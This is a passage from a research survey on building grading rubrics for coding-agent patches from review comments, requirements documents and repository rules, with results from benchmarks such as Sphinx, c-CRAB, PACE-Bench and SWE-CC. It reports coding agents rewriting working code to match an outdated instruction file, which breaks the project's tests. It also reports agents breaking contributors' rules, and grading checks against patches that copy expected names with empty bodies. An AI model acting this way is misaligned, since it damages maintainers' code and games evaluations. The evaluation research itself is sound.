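The main difficulty with review comments is that a reviewer criticises one attempt and has no reason to mention the requirements it already meets. Even carefully worded criteria drawn from the comments therefore describe that attempt's faults, which may have little in common with the requirements of the task.

A rubric drawn only from review comments can omit essential requirements, as the configurable timeout from the opening example shows. If the project's own developer had applied the new setting to both downloads and uploads but forgotten to document it, the reviewer would have asked only for documentation, and the rubric would have a single criterion. The agent's patch, which included documentation but overlooked uploads, would then score 1.0 instead of 0.8. A patch that documented the setting without implementing it would also score 1.0.

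The comments are incomplete even as a record of one attempt. Zhang and colleagues report that independent experts reviewed the same 50 pull requests several times, and each pass found real issues that the previous one had missed, with no sign of levelling off.

Pooling review comments on several attempts at the same task would cover more requirements, because different attempts have different faults. The rubric would still omit any requirement that every attempt met. This does no harm if the rubric is only used to rank those attempts, but in training the policy could stop meeting the requirement without losing any reward. It seems safer to start with criteria from the issue and the code, then use review comments to add what those sources lack. Maintainers could also write criteria for the task itself, as they do for the FrontierCode benchmark.

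### Sphinx: checklists from a comparison of two versions

*Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), unrelated to the documentation tool, is a project by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Rochester to train and test models that review pull requests. The researchers considered human comments too noisy and too loosely connected to the code, so they instead made their own reviews from about 45,000 merged pull requests, each of which changed a single file.

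For each pull request, GPT-4o first writes an instruction based on the description and the merged change. It then follows that instruction on the original code, which produces an imitation pull request with plausible mistakes. Next, it compares this version with the merged code and writes review comments on the differences, or "No comment" if the two are equally good. Finally, it breaks the comments down into a checklist of small actions.

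The benchmark has 2,500 pull requests in five programming languages, of which 2,250 have faults and 250 do not. A model under test reviews the imitation code, and a judge counts how many checklist items its review addresses. The score for each language is

Score = 0.9 × F + 0.1 × N,

where F is the average share of checklist items that the model covers on faulty code, and N is the share of sound pull requests on which it correctly makes no suggestions. A model that never made any suggestions would score 0.1, or 10 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 scored 34.2, and a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on Sphinx's data scored 41.1.

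The checklist is also used to compute a reward. In a form of reinforcement learning called Checklist Reward Policy Optimization, the model writes 16 reviews of the same pull request. The reward is R = γ × r, where r is the judge's score for checklist coverage and γ penalizes length, because a long, rambling review will mention more items by chance. γ stays at 1 until the review is much longer than the checklist calls for, and then falls to a fixed minimum.

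For a 14-billion-parameter model, imitating the generated reviews raised the score from 25.2 to 28.4, and training with the checklist reward then raised it to 30.2. In a test with a smaller model, the checklist reward led to a score of 25.7, compared with 25.1 for a reward from a general-purpose judge, a small advantage given the paper's emphasis on it. Without the length penalty, coverage was almost the same (25.4), but the reviews became too wordy.

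Sphinx's checklists would be risky as rubrics for patches because they use the merged code as their only standard. One pull request in the paper fixes a bug in how Feast, a data tool for machine learning, uses an SQL registry. The checklist's two items require a stricter text type in a configuration class and descriptions of two fields. Both come from the merged version, and neither checks whether the bug is fixed. As grading criteria, they would penalise a correct patch that used the ordinary text type.

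Twenty software engineers rated a sample of Sphinx's reviews and checklists at 4.13 out of 5 on average. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) also uses generated comments, because its researchers found few human ones on the agent sessions they wanted to study. It derives the comments from the differences between a first version and the merged one. It checks them more directly, by comparing them with human comments that the generating model had not seen.

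### c-CRAB: review comments as tests

c-CRAB, a benchmark from March 2026, turns human review comments into executable tests. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, began with 1,313 comments on 671 pull requests. GPT-5.2 removed those without a specific, checkable problem, which left 595. For each remaining comment, it had up to three tries to write a test that failed on the code the reviewer had seen and passed on the code after the author's response. It succeeded for 481 comments. A coding agent then received each of these comments and tried to fix the code without seeing the test. The researchers kept only the comments for which the agent succeeded, which left 234 tests from 184 pull requests.

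c-CRAB grades a review tool by having it review each original pull request, giving its comments to the same coding agent used for every tool, and running the tests on the agent's revision. Revisions based on Claude Code's reviews passed 32.1% of the tests, the best result among four tools, and 41.5% of the tests passed with at least one tool's reviews. The tools did especially badly on comments about design and documentation, which depend on knowing the project. Yet when two annotators inspected 92 of the tools' comments, they judged 84% useful. The human reviewers had evidently left out many valid points, so a rubric made from their comments would omit those points too.

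Only 42 of the 234 tests run the code and check its behavior. The other 192 (82.1%) check the source text or the interface for the change the reviewer wanted. In a pull request for the analytics product PostHog, a reviewer asked for an unlimited `TextField` in place of a text field limited to 200 characters, in case somebody entered three column names of 60 characters each. The test looks for `TextField` in the source. But in the line printed in the paper, the limit applies to each name separately, so the reviewer's example would have fitted. There may still have been good reasons to remove the limit, but the test requires the change even if the reviewer's argument for it was wrong.

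Sphinx and c-CRAB were both designed to grade reviews, and someone who wants to grade patches would have to adapt either one.

| | Sphinx | c-CRAB |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the requirements | Differences between model-written and merged code | Human reviewers' comments |
| Form | Checklist in plain language | Executable tests |
| Who or what decides | A language model | The test result, after a coding agent has revised the code |
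| Main loss | No evidence that a maintainer cared about an item | 82% of the original comments drop out |
| Typical over-specification | Copying details of the merged code | Requiring a particular name or construct |

The c-CRAB tests are more likely to represent what reviewers wanted, and a test gives the same result every time it runs on the same code. But each was written for revisions of one pull request. Like the pylint test, which depends on one helper's name, the test for the keyboard comment calls `check_keyboard_type`, so it would fail a correct patch that renamed or replaced that function. A judge using a plain-language criterion could accept that patch.

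When reviewers ask for changes to style or structure, a test that searches the source text has little advantage over a criterion applied by a judge. Neither runs the code, and the judge can recognise an equivalent solution. Tests are more useful for objections about behaviour, so a rubric drawn from review could reasonably use both.

### How little review there is

Many rejected pull requests have no explanation to turn into grading criteria. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five coding agents and 109 from people. In 67.9% of them, nobody had explained the rejection. The share was 62.4% for people's pull requests, so the lack of explanation is only partly a reaction to AI. Among the agents, the share ranged from 49.5% for Devin and Claude Code to 82.6% for OpenAI Codex and Cursor.

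When there is a reason for a rejection, it often has nothing to do with the quality of the code. The most common reason Nakashima and colleagues found was that someone had chosen another solution or pull request. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), a manual inspection of 353 rejections attributes only 35.7% to a visible failure by the agent, which gives little support to treating every rejection as a sign of a bad patch. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that 38% of 600 rejected pull requests never received meaningful attention from a human reviewer.

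Accepted pull requests don't provide much more material. Cynthia and colleagues examined 6,819, of which 1,501 had review comments, 9,403 in total. Their filters kept 2,735 of these comments, or 29%. The filters removed acknowledgements, bare links, non-English comments, and everything written by bots or by people outside the group of developers being studied. Some of the discarded comments may therefore have been good objections.

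Criteria from review are thus mainly available for projects with active maintainers who comment often. A collection of tasks graded on these criteria would overrepresent those projects and the kinds of change that people tend to argue about.

### Learning from users' reactions

Developers who work directly with an agent often react to its work without writing a formal review, such as by asking for a correction, changing direction or telling the agent to undo something. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these reactions to train a critic, a model that predicts whether an agent's work will succeed. The data were about 152,000 segments from OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. Each segment runs from a user's request to the point where the agent signals that it has finished.

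The measure of success was code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final merged change. The researchers could calculate it for only about 4% of the segments. To learn from the rest, they had OpenAI's o3 label every segment with the same 24 features. Thirteen describe the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests or misunderstanding the request. Nine describe the user's response, including its general tone, and two record outside problems such as network failures. The 4-billion-parameter critic learned to predict both the features and code survival.

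They tested the critic on 148 SWE-bench Verified tasks for which some of eight attempts had passed and others had failed. The attempt the critic chose passed 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice and 63.6% for a critic trained without the 24 features. But the benefit depended on how the critic was trained. A version that learned to predict the exact share of surviving code did worse than random choice, at 45.6%.

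These features amount to a generic rubric for how the agent and user worked together. Because they apply to any task, the researchers could label every segment, including the great majority with no known outcome. However, the features do not cover the requirements of any particular task.

Wang and colleagues also used the critic to choose training examples for a coding model, which then solved 239 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified instead of 233. Choosing examples by actual code survival worked better, with 252 tasks solved. No published work appears to train a coding policy on per-task rubrics taken directly from review threads. Sphinx trains models to write reviews, while *SWE-TRACE* rewards a coding agent with criteria that come from the issue and the repository. Training on rubrics from review threads would be difficult because usable threads are scarce and because a policy makes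 many different attempts at each task, most of which will not share the faults the reviewer happened to see.

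## Criteria drawn from requirements documents and repository rules

Work on company software often starts from a requirements document instead of an issue. A product requirements document (PRD), usually written before the code, describes what a feature must do and includes business rules, boundary conditions and technical constraints. A design document describes how the team intends to build the feature. An acceptance criterion is a condition the finished work must meet before the people who requested it will accept it.

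Suppose an online shop wants to offer refunds. Its product requirements document (PRD) might state that customers can claim within 30 days, that a refund cannot exceed the amount paid, and that existing orders must keep working. One acceptance criterion could be that the shop refuses a claim made on day 31. The PRD allows developers to either extend the existing order module or build a separate service, and a design document would specify which. An issue is usually narrower than a PRD and leaves out more of what counts as a fix.

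A product requirements document gives a rubric writer many requirements that an issue or a review comment would omit. But the document leaves the design open, so the writer can easily mistake one team's design for a requirement.

### How PACE-Bench turns work records into criteria

*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduced PACE-Bench, a benchmark of 43 tasks from companies' established repositories. The median reference patch changes 1,465 lines in 15 files, compared with about 15 lines in one file for SWE-bench.

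Each task comes from a record of a developer working with an agent, which includes their conversation, the repository before the work, and the change the developer accepted. A language model combines any task documents and the developer's messages into one product requirements document (PRD). It replaces an earlier instruction with a later one if the change is explicit, and rewrites progress reports as work still to do. In 32 of the 43 tasks, the final PRD includes something the developer added after the initial request, so most of these documents were not complete before coding began. *SWE-Clar* (2026) similarly uses conversations between clients and freelancers for 100 tasks based on jobs from the hiring site Upwork.

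These conversations also contain names that the agent made up. In the refund example, an agent might create a class `RefundValidator`, and the developer might then ask for `RefundValidator` to check the currency too. The name now appears in a human request, but the shop only needs refunds to include a currency check. PACE-Bench therefore does not require a name merely because generated code introduced it. An address that other services call is binding if the original document names it. The evaluator uses other names only to find the relevant code.

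The rule is meant to prevent failures like pylint-4551, where the tests required one particular helper function. Liu and colleagues do not measure how well the rule works, and they acknowledge that a document's origin does not show when a name in it first appeared.

The researchers derive the criteria, which they call Code Points, from two lists. A model reads the PRD without the code and lists the required behaviours. In a separate pass, it reads the reference patch without the PRD and lists the changes, without guessing their purpose. A further step compares the lists, drops changes that the PRD does not support, such as incidental tidying, and refers requirements with no matching change to experts. This is safer than using the merged code as the only standard, as in the code-review benchmark Sphinx.

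Automatic screening left 75 tasks, from which experts in the relevant business areas chose 43. They looked for unsupported, ambiguous, duplicate and missing entries, and revised or removed 56 candidate criteria. The final set has 750 criteria, about 17 per task. Each has a weight and a list of permitted alternatives. The researchers froze all of this before evaluating any agent.

### Scoring a patch without running it

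PACE-Bench scores a patch in three stages. First, a program looks for clear violations of explicit constraints, such as a missing interface that the PRD requires by name. It can mark a criterion as failed but not as passed. The second stage collects the code relevant to each criterion and follows calls between functions to check whether the rest of the application uses the new code. Claude Opus 4.8 then judges each condition and cites the code that supports its verdict.

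Fixed rules turn these judgments into a verdict of Covered, Partial or Missing, worth 1, 0.5 or 0. The task's score is the weighted average of the verdicts, multiplied by 100. A patch counts as a complete delivery if it scores at least 95 and no criterion is Missing.

GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an average score of 78.1, but it completed only six of the 43 tasks (14.0%). Seven other models in the main comparison averaged between 52.1 and 68.8. Unfinished features and failures to connect new code to the application caused 72.0% of the lost marks. For example, an agent might write a correct refund handler but never register it with the shop's checkout.

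Tasks scored lower when more of their criteria had to be inferred from the PRD. The average score was 75.0 for tasks where fewer than a quarter of the criteria were inferred and 56.8 where more than half were. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that agents struggle to interpret requirements, but some inferred criteria may also go beyond what the PRD requires. The evidence for the correlation is weaker after correction for the 12 task features they examined, with a p-value of 0.076.

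### How accurate the verdicts are

The reference patches averaged 98.35 out of 100. Experts examined the 14 criteria these patches did not fully meet and concluded that the accepted code had omitted something the PRD required. Empty patches and unrelated changes scored zero. Patches with the expected names but empty function bodies scored 4.03, so an agent could gain little by copying names.

Three technical annotators who had not audited the criteria reviewed all 750 verdicts on one set of patches by Qwen3.7-Max. The researchers then compared the annotators' conclusions with the results of several methods for judging the same patches.

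| Judging method | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| Full procedure | 95.2% |
| Judge sees the whole diff instead of selected code | 87.7% |
| Agent searches the repository itself, using the full criteria | 78.0% |
| Judge gives one verdict without checking each condition | 76.3% |
| Judge sees only a short description of each criterion | 70.3% |

Precise wording evidently matters a great deal, but 95.2% is probably an overestimate. The annotators reviewed verdicts and cited evidence they could see, which makes agreement more likely than if they had graded independently. This may also have favoured the full procedure over the others.

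The judge was fairly consistent. Three rounds of grading the same patches gave average scores of 66.7, 66.5 and 66.4. Scores for individual tasks varied about 3.7 times as much when the agent repeated the work as when the judge repeated the grading.

None of these checks measures how often the criteria reject a correct patch with a different architecture. The reference patches' high score is weak evidence here, because those patches helped shape the criteria. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct check. One author writes tests from a description of the required behaviour, while another independently writes a solution from the same description. For some tasks, the researchers also run the tests on valid alternative solutions and deliberately faulty ones.

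### Freedom of design and partial credit

Letting agents choose their own design makes grading harder even when the judge can run the code. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (Fu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents PRDBench, a set of 50 Python projects that agents build from scratch. Coding agents wrote the product requirements documents (PRDs) and most of the 1,258 checks, and people spent about eight hours inspecting each project. With fixed interfaces, a specially trained judge agreed with human graders on more than 90% of checks. When the coding agents could choose their own interfaces, the judge had to adapt the tests to each project, and the researchers could no longer reliably separate the agents' mistakes from the judge's. They recommend fixed interfaces, which make grading more reliable by removing some of the freedom a PRD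 leaves.

Requirements documents can also show which conditions are essential, which an average score doesn't show. *JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 web-application problems based on interviews with more than 30 practitioners at the retailer JD.com. Its 2,596 criteria are grouped into tasks, and some are mandatory because the user's main goal depends on them. A core task passes only if the application meets all of the task's mandatory criteria and at least 80% of its criteria overall. The application succeeds only if every core task passes.

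Five models averaged a task score of 87.69%, but only 51.52% of their applications succeeded. One financial dashboard scored 90.48% even though it silently changed a negative transfer to a positive one and offered it for confirmation. Similarly, the configurable-timeout patch scored 0.8 but would fail if the criterion about both call sites were mandatory.

Mandatory criteria make judging errors more serious. If a judge wrongly failed 3% of met criteria, independently of one another, an application that met 15 mandatory criteria would be rejected about 37% of the time. Qiao and colleagues found 83.47% agreement between their judge and people on individual criteria, but have not yet compared the pass-or-fail results for whole applications with human decisions.

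Design documents have had less attention. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) examined 980 architectural decision records, which are short notes on design choices, from 109 repositories. Models spotted violations accurately when a decision was explicit and visible in the code, but could not replace experts for other decisions. Criteria based on these records make sense only if the team still insists on the design. Otherwise, alternative designs that the PRD allows would fail.

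### SWE-CC: rules for every change in a repository

Many projects also publish rules that apply to every contribution. Django's guidelines, for instance, require tests to use `assertIs` when they check for true or false. An agent's patch that uses `assertTrue` can pass all the designated tests and still break this rule.

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) turned repository rules into a benchmark called SWE-CC. Claude Opus 5 read the contributor documentation of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and extracted 1,759 separate rules. For each rule, it recorded the original sentence, when the rule applies and what the rule requires.

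The researchers kept a rule only if an agent's work would produce evidence of compliance and they could say exactly what counts as failure, without words such as "reasonably" or "appropriate". They also removed duplicates and rules that depend on outside facts, such as whether someone is a first-time contributor. This left 989 rules, of which 823 were mandatory and the rest recommendations. A gently worded rule still counted as mandatory if only one outcome could satisfy it.

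Claude Opus 5 then wrote a small program, or checker, for each of the 823 rules. One part finds what the rule applies to, and the other tests whether the agent's work complies. For SymPy's limit on commit summaries, the first part finds every commit the agent made, and the second checks that the summary line has no more than 71 characters. If the first part finds nothing, the rule does not apply and the agent earns no credit for it. Separating inapplicable rules from satisfied ones in a per-task rubric would likewise stop an empty patch from earning credit for doing no damage.

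Of the 823 checkers, 294 test their rule exactly and 529 use an approximation. For example, Django commit summaries should be in the past tense, so the checker looks for a first verb that ends in "-ed" or is on a list of 118 irregular forms. Its results matched a human reader's on 99.6% of 3,661 commits.

Every checker had to pass small tests of its own. Two software engineers then independently reviewed 150 of them without seeing the model's assessment. They agreed on 94.0% of their decisions and accepted 87.2% of the checkers, weighted for project size. So about one in eight is probably faulty, most often because it applies a rule too widely. The researchers did not correct the faulty ones after the review.

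### How often agents break the rules

Four models, each in two agent frameworks, attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and also had to write commits and a pull-request description. When given a link to the guidelines and told to read them first, the agents broke 43.1% of the applicable rules. They never tried to open the guidelines in 71.1% of runs. Putting the extracted rules in a local file raised compliance by 8.75 percentage points, so failing to find the rules explained only part of the violations.

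The headline figure depends heavily on rules about AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing which tools were used. Going by the paper's results for each category, these rules account for about two-fifths of the violations. Without them, the agents would have broken about a third of the applicable rules. Eighteen checkers are for rules that involve a human contributor, such as certifying that a person has read and understood the change. An agent working alone cannot honestly comply with such a rule. These violations matter to maintainers but are weak evidence about the quality of the code.

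Among runs that solved the task, a judge would miss 50.3% of the violations without the record of the agent's actions, which shows, for example, whether the agent ran the tests before committing.

### When to use a program and when to use a judge

Dang and colleagues chose not to use a model as judge because its verdicts could change between gradings and would depend on the model's biases. A program always gives the same verdict on the same run, but that verdict can be wrong every time. Whether a program or a model is the better judge depends on what the rule requires.

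| Rule | Better check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A commit summary has at most 71 characters | Program | It only has to count |
| A new test fails on the code before the fix | Program that runs the test | A judge reading the diff would have to guess |
| Write "astropy" for the software package and "Astropy" for the project | Judge | The right spelling depends on the meaning of the sentence |
| A change keeps existing clients working | Tests for known clients, plus a judge | There are many ways to break or preserve compatibility |

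OpenAI gives similar advice for its coding agent Codex. In *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, Srikanth (2026) recommends tests and automatic style checkers for anything a program can decide, and written rules for matters that need judgment. His example is a rule that warns reviewers about renaming an internal notification called `rawResponseItem/completed`. Another OpenAI product listens for that name, but the change looks like harmless tidying and the code still compiles. In OpenAI's tests, reviews with such rules found 98% of the required problems, compared with 58.3% without them.

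A repository-wide rule belongs in a per-task rubric if agents have a real opportunity to break it during the task and it takes judgment to decide whether they did. The notification rule would suit a task that changes Codex's messages to other programs, but not one that corrects Codex's documentation. Srikanth suggests trying each rule on a change that breaks it, a similar change that doesn't, and an unrelated change.

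Adding every applicable rule to a rubric would give the rules too much weight relative to the task. The solved runs in SWE-CC triggered 22.6 rules on average. If each rule had a weight of 1 in a rubric with 20 task criteria of average weight 2, the rules would make up more than a third of the score. It is better to report compliance separately, as SWE-CC does, and add only the rules that matter to the particular change to the rubric.

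### Documents that contradict the code

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the written instructions for agents contradicted the code. An instruction file might specify `print` messages when every existing module used Python's logging system. Claude Code and Codex CLI followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

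Adding a one-sentence instruction to follow the code changed this, and 91.4% of the agents' choices then matched the code. The experiment tested coding agents, but a rubric generator reading the same file could easily make the same mistake. It might require `print` and penalise a patch that matched the rest of the project.

A PRD is meant to change what the code does, so a generator should not always trust the code over the PRD. If the shop's code allows refunds for 14 days and the new PRD allows 30, the code has to change. A disputed convention may also be a plan that the team has not yet carried out. Xu and Wu separate instructions, such as "Run the tests before you commit", from descriptions, such as "We use print for progress messages". A generator can check a description against the code. If the file's history doesn't settle a remaining conflict, the generator should ask the team or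 omit the criterion.

### Documents that are out of date

An outdated document can contain errors that are harder to notice. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a combat specification that still named character statistics the developers had moved to a new system. An agent that relied on it connected the damage calculations to obsolete code. A rubric based on that specification would have rewarded the mistake. The project now has a program that warns when code changes without a matching specification update, and a rubric's author could run a similar check before writing the rubric.

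*SpecPath* (2026) proposes a list that marks each requirement as active, superseded or cancelled, but the idea is untested. PACE-Bench does something similar once, when it combines the developer's messages. It then freezes its criteria, which keeps the comparison between agents fair, but any later change to the requirements needs a new version of the rubric. Such changes are common in the tasks of Feng and colleagues, where 85 of 147 groups of later requirements depended on information that was not available earlier, so no rubric written from the first request could have included them.

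### Requirements that are only aspirations

A PRD may also include a line such as "Refunds should be fast". This could mean how soon the page responds or how soon the customer gets the money, and it sets no limit for either. *Light over Heavy* (2025), a study of performance requirements, lists "The system should be fast" among requirements that don't make clear how much is enough. Even "at least 1,000 users" is imprecise by its standards, because it doesn't show how much a higher number would be worth. But it is precise enough for a pass-or-fail criterion, which needs only a clear point of failure.

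A rubric generator might write "The refund page responds within 200 milliseconds". That limit is easy to check in principle, but it is invented and could reject a patch that everyone at the shop would consider fast. A judge reading a diff also could not measure the response time. SWE-CC would drop the requirement, which avoids imposing an invented limit but leaves the page's speed unchecked.

If the team has set a limit elsewhere, such as in a service agreement, the rubric can use it and a program can measure the result. Otherwise, the author can ask the team for a limit or compare attempts with each other. JoyFrontBench uses comparison for visual quality. Its judge decides whether each application looks better than, the same as or worse than a reference version, and the result affects the average score but cannot make the application fail. A rubric could treat speed the same way, using measured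 times instead of a judge's opinion.

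## Coverage and validity: what a rubric omits and what it wrongly demands

Issues, review comments and requirements documents all leave out some of what a task requires, and a rubric generator can add demands found in none of them. Either fault can rank the wrong patch first, even if the judge makes no mistakes. In November 2026, Gerek and colleagues at Faros AI published a large comparison of rubric scores with test results, with case studies of patches where the two conflict.

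### Omission, over-specification and rating error

Gerek and colleagues start from an ideal checklist, which they call the requirement population. It contains every property that the task requires of a patch and that a reader can check from the issue and the diff. Each property has the weight that a maintainer who knows the repository would give it. The ideal score of a patch is the weighted share of this list that it satisfies. Nobody ever writes out the full list, so a real rubric is only the generator's sample from it, and the score can go wrong in three ways:

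- An omission is a requirement that no criterion captures.
- An over-specification is a criterion that rejects a correct patch because it demands something the task does not require.
- A rating error is a wrong verdict by the judge on a sound criterion.

In the configurable-timeout example, leaving out the criterion about both call sites would be an omission. Requiring the setting to be called `request_timeout` would be over-specification, unless the issue asked for that name. If the judge failed to notice that a patch applied the setting to uploads, that would be a rating error.

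Grading the same patch again can reveal only rating errors, and only if the judge gives a different rating. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, explain this with a distinction from educational testing. Reliability means that repeated gradings give the same result, and content validity means that the criteria represent what the evaluator intends to measure. A rubric can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, classes vague wording as a fault of one criterion but a missing criterion as a fault of the whole rubric. Someone who checks the criteria one at a time could approve them all without noticing that one is missing.

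Two maintainers could well write different ideal lists for the same task, since maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the changes their own projects had merged. The ideal list also excludes anything that a reader could discover only by running the code, so even a rubric that covered the whole list could not guarantee a working patch.

### Coverage and validity as numbers

Suppose that a task has 10 requirements and a rubric has 12 criteria, 8 of which each match a different requirement. Then

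coverage = 8/10 = 0.80, and

share of valid criteria = 8/12 ≈ 0.67.

*FinAutoRubric* (2026), which generates rubrics for financial research, measures coverage in the same way, as the share of experts' criteria that at least one generated criterion matches. If two of the 8 matching criteria were duplicates that checked the same requirement, coverage would fall to 0.70, but the share of valid criteria would still be 0.67.

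An evaluator needs both numbers, because a generator can raise coverage by listing as many criteria as possible, or raise validity by listing only the safest ones. When both fall short, a worse patch can outscore a better one even if every criterion is rated correctly. Suppose all 12 criteria have equal weight and the four unmatched ones each prescribe a detail of one particular design. A patch that meets all 10 requirements with a different design scores 8/12, or 0.67. A patch that follows the expected design but violates the two omitted requirements scores 12/12, or 1.0.

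The weights can also be wrong even when the criteria are right. Aich and colleagues propose a measure called failure score retention, the highest score a response can keep after failing exactly one core criterion. If the first three criteria in the timeout rubric are core, the lightest of them has 2 of the 10 points, so the retention is 0.8. The agent's patch got this score with uploads still broken. Aich and colleagues also report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. However, the "expert panel" that decided which criteria were essential consisted of personas played by GPT-5.5, so this result depends on a model's judgment.

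### The generator's instructions

Gerek and colleagues adapted Agentic Rubrics, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate the rubrics. They wanted criteria that any correct implementation could satisfy, so they instructed the model not to require a particular function name, expression or location unless the issue did, and to prefer phrases such as "anywhere in the diff". They also instructed it to avoid criteria that could be checked only by running the code or seeing unchanged files.

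Before giving a criterion the top weight of 3, the generator had to check whether a patch could be correct without meeting it. Criteria about new tests, documentation or changelogs could have a weight of at most 1.

The rest of the prompt still came largely from Agentic Rubrics, including the instruction to tie every criterion to exact files, symbols or strings. That instruction conflicts with the new advice, which a generator may violate by naming `compiler.py` in a criterion.

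The number of criteria depends on the size of the reference patch:

N = min(60, round(8 + L/12)),

where L is the number of lines added and removed. The median reference patch changes 7 lines, which gives a target of 9 criteria, and a patch of 120 lines would give 18. The generator learns this target and nothing else about the reference patch, and it may deviate from the number. The finished rubrics had between 8 and 24 criteria, with a median of 10. An open issue has no reference patch to measure, so a team grading live work would need another rule.

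The researchers refined the rubric generator's instructions with an automatic prompt optimiser, using 809 patches with known test results from 185 tasks. A rubric earned full marks if patches that passed the tests scored 1 and patches that failed scored less. This discourages over-specification, but it also penalises criteria that expose faults the tests miss, because such criteria lower the scores of passing patches. The optimiser therefore favoured, to some extent, instructions that produced rubrics with the same gaps as the tests.

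### How well the scores ordered patches

To validate the scores, Gerek and colleagues collected public submissions to SWE-bench Verified from fifteen systems, which had resolved between 25.2% and 79.2% of the tasks they attempted. GPT-5.4 judged 7,291 patches once each, but eight others were too long for it to judge.

The main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the same quantity as the AUC reported for Dockerless, but here the researchers calculated it separately for each task and then averaged the results. For each task, they paired every resolved patch with every unresolved one. A pair counts as 1 if the resolved patch has the higher score, 0.5 if the scores are tied and 0 otherwise, and the task's AUROC is the average over all pairs. If the resolved patches score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and the unresolved ones 0.6 and 0.3, five of the six pairs are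 in the right order and one is tied, so the AUROC is 5.5/6, or about 0.92. Perfect ordering gives 1, and random scores would give 0.5 on average.

The measure needs at least one good and one bad patch per task, which left 400 of the 500 tasks. Their mean AUROC was 0.826, with a 95% interval of 0.805 to 0.847. The median was higher, at 0.901, because low results on some tasks pulled the mean down. The rubric ordered the patches perfectly on 109 tasks (27%) and no better than chance on 35 (9%). A user could not have identified those 35 tasks from the score alone.

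Of the 500 tasks, 85 were also used to tune the prompt. The mean was 0.760 on those 85 and 0.838 on the rest, so the tuning evidently did not inflate the result.

Across all tasks, resolved patches averaged 0.836 and unresolved ones 0.513, but about 18% of the unresolved patches scored at least as high as the average resolved patch, and 7.8% of the resolved patches scored no higher than the average unresolved one. By this measure, the rubric scored failing patches too high more often than it scored passing ones too low.

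### Why integrity criteria barely help

The four groups of criteria did not contribute equally. Using only the criteria from one group, the mean AUROC was:

| Criteria | AUROC |
|---|---|
| File change | 0.773 |
| Spec alignment | 0.766 |
| Runtime | 0.760 |
| Integrity | 0.583 |

Most agents avoid the shortcuts and side effects that integrity criteria forbid, whether or not they fix the bug, as the empty patch does in the timeout example. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that patches that failed the tests still scored well on integrity in their rubrics.

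These criteria can be valid despite a low AUROC, since a maintainer may reject a patch for an unwanted dependency that no test would detect. But they add points to good and bad patches alike, so a high total is weaker evidence that the patch works. Reporting integrity separately, or using it only to deduct points, would avoid this.

### Ranking systems by their failures

A graded score can add most among failing patches, because tests give them all the same result. Gerek and colleagues ranked the fifteen systems by the average score of their failing patches, and the order nearly matched the ranking by share of tasks resolved. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.968. It was still 0.914 on only the 42 tasks that every system failed, so the match is not simply due to stronger systems failing on different tasks.

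This is encouraging for a company that wants to compare agents on repositories without usable tests. But the weakest system resolved about a quarter of its tasks and the strongest nearly four-fifths, a gap much easier to detect than the few points that may separate two current models. A judge that merely rewarded competent-looking code might also produce this ranking.

The detailed test records offer a partial check on the rubric scores. Some of the designated tests fail before the fix and must pass after it. Failing patches that passed none of these tests had an average rubric score of 0.474, compared with 0.719 for those that passed some and 0.684 for those that passed all of them but broke something else. The score therefore reflects partial progress. However, 2,999 of the 3,606 failing patches passed none of these tests, and the tests cannot show whether the rubric was right to score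 some of those patches above others.

Rubric scores also separated passing patches from failing ones less well as the systems improved. The weakest system's passing patches scored 0.480 higher on average than its failing ones, while the gap for the strongest, built on Claude Opus 4.5, was only 0.062. Some of the strongest system's failures may have been correct patches that unfair tests rejected, and others may have contained subtle faults that the rubric did not cover. In either case, a high score is weak evidence that a particular patch from a strong agent will pass.

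### Reference patches and regenerated rubrics

A reference patch should meet almost every valid criterion, so its score is a rough check for over-specification. The 500 reference patches averaged 0.814. Only 59 met every criterion, and 47 scored below 0.5. Across all 500, the average was lowest on file-change criteria (0.750) and highest on integrity criteria (0.883).

A patch can lose a point because the criterion was over-specified, the accepted patch was imperfect, or the judge made an error, and the average does not separate these causes. Reference patches had averaged about the same, 0.82, under the rubrics of Raghavendra and colleagues, which lacked the new instructions. The generator and judge had also changed, but the comparison gives no sign that telling the model to avoid over-specification had much effect. Resolved patches that resembled the reference also scored higher than those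 that did not, as would happen if criteria were over-specified.

Gerek and colleagues then measured how much the scores depend on chance. For each of 100 tasks, they generated three rubrics independently and graded four patches five times with each rubric. A patch's score had a standard deviation of 0.020 across gradings with the same rubric and 0.081 between rubrics, about four times as large. Two rubrics for the same task differed by 0.11 on average in the score they gave a patch, and they ranked the four patches in the same order on only about a third of the tasks.

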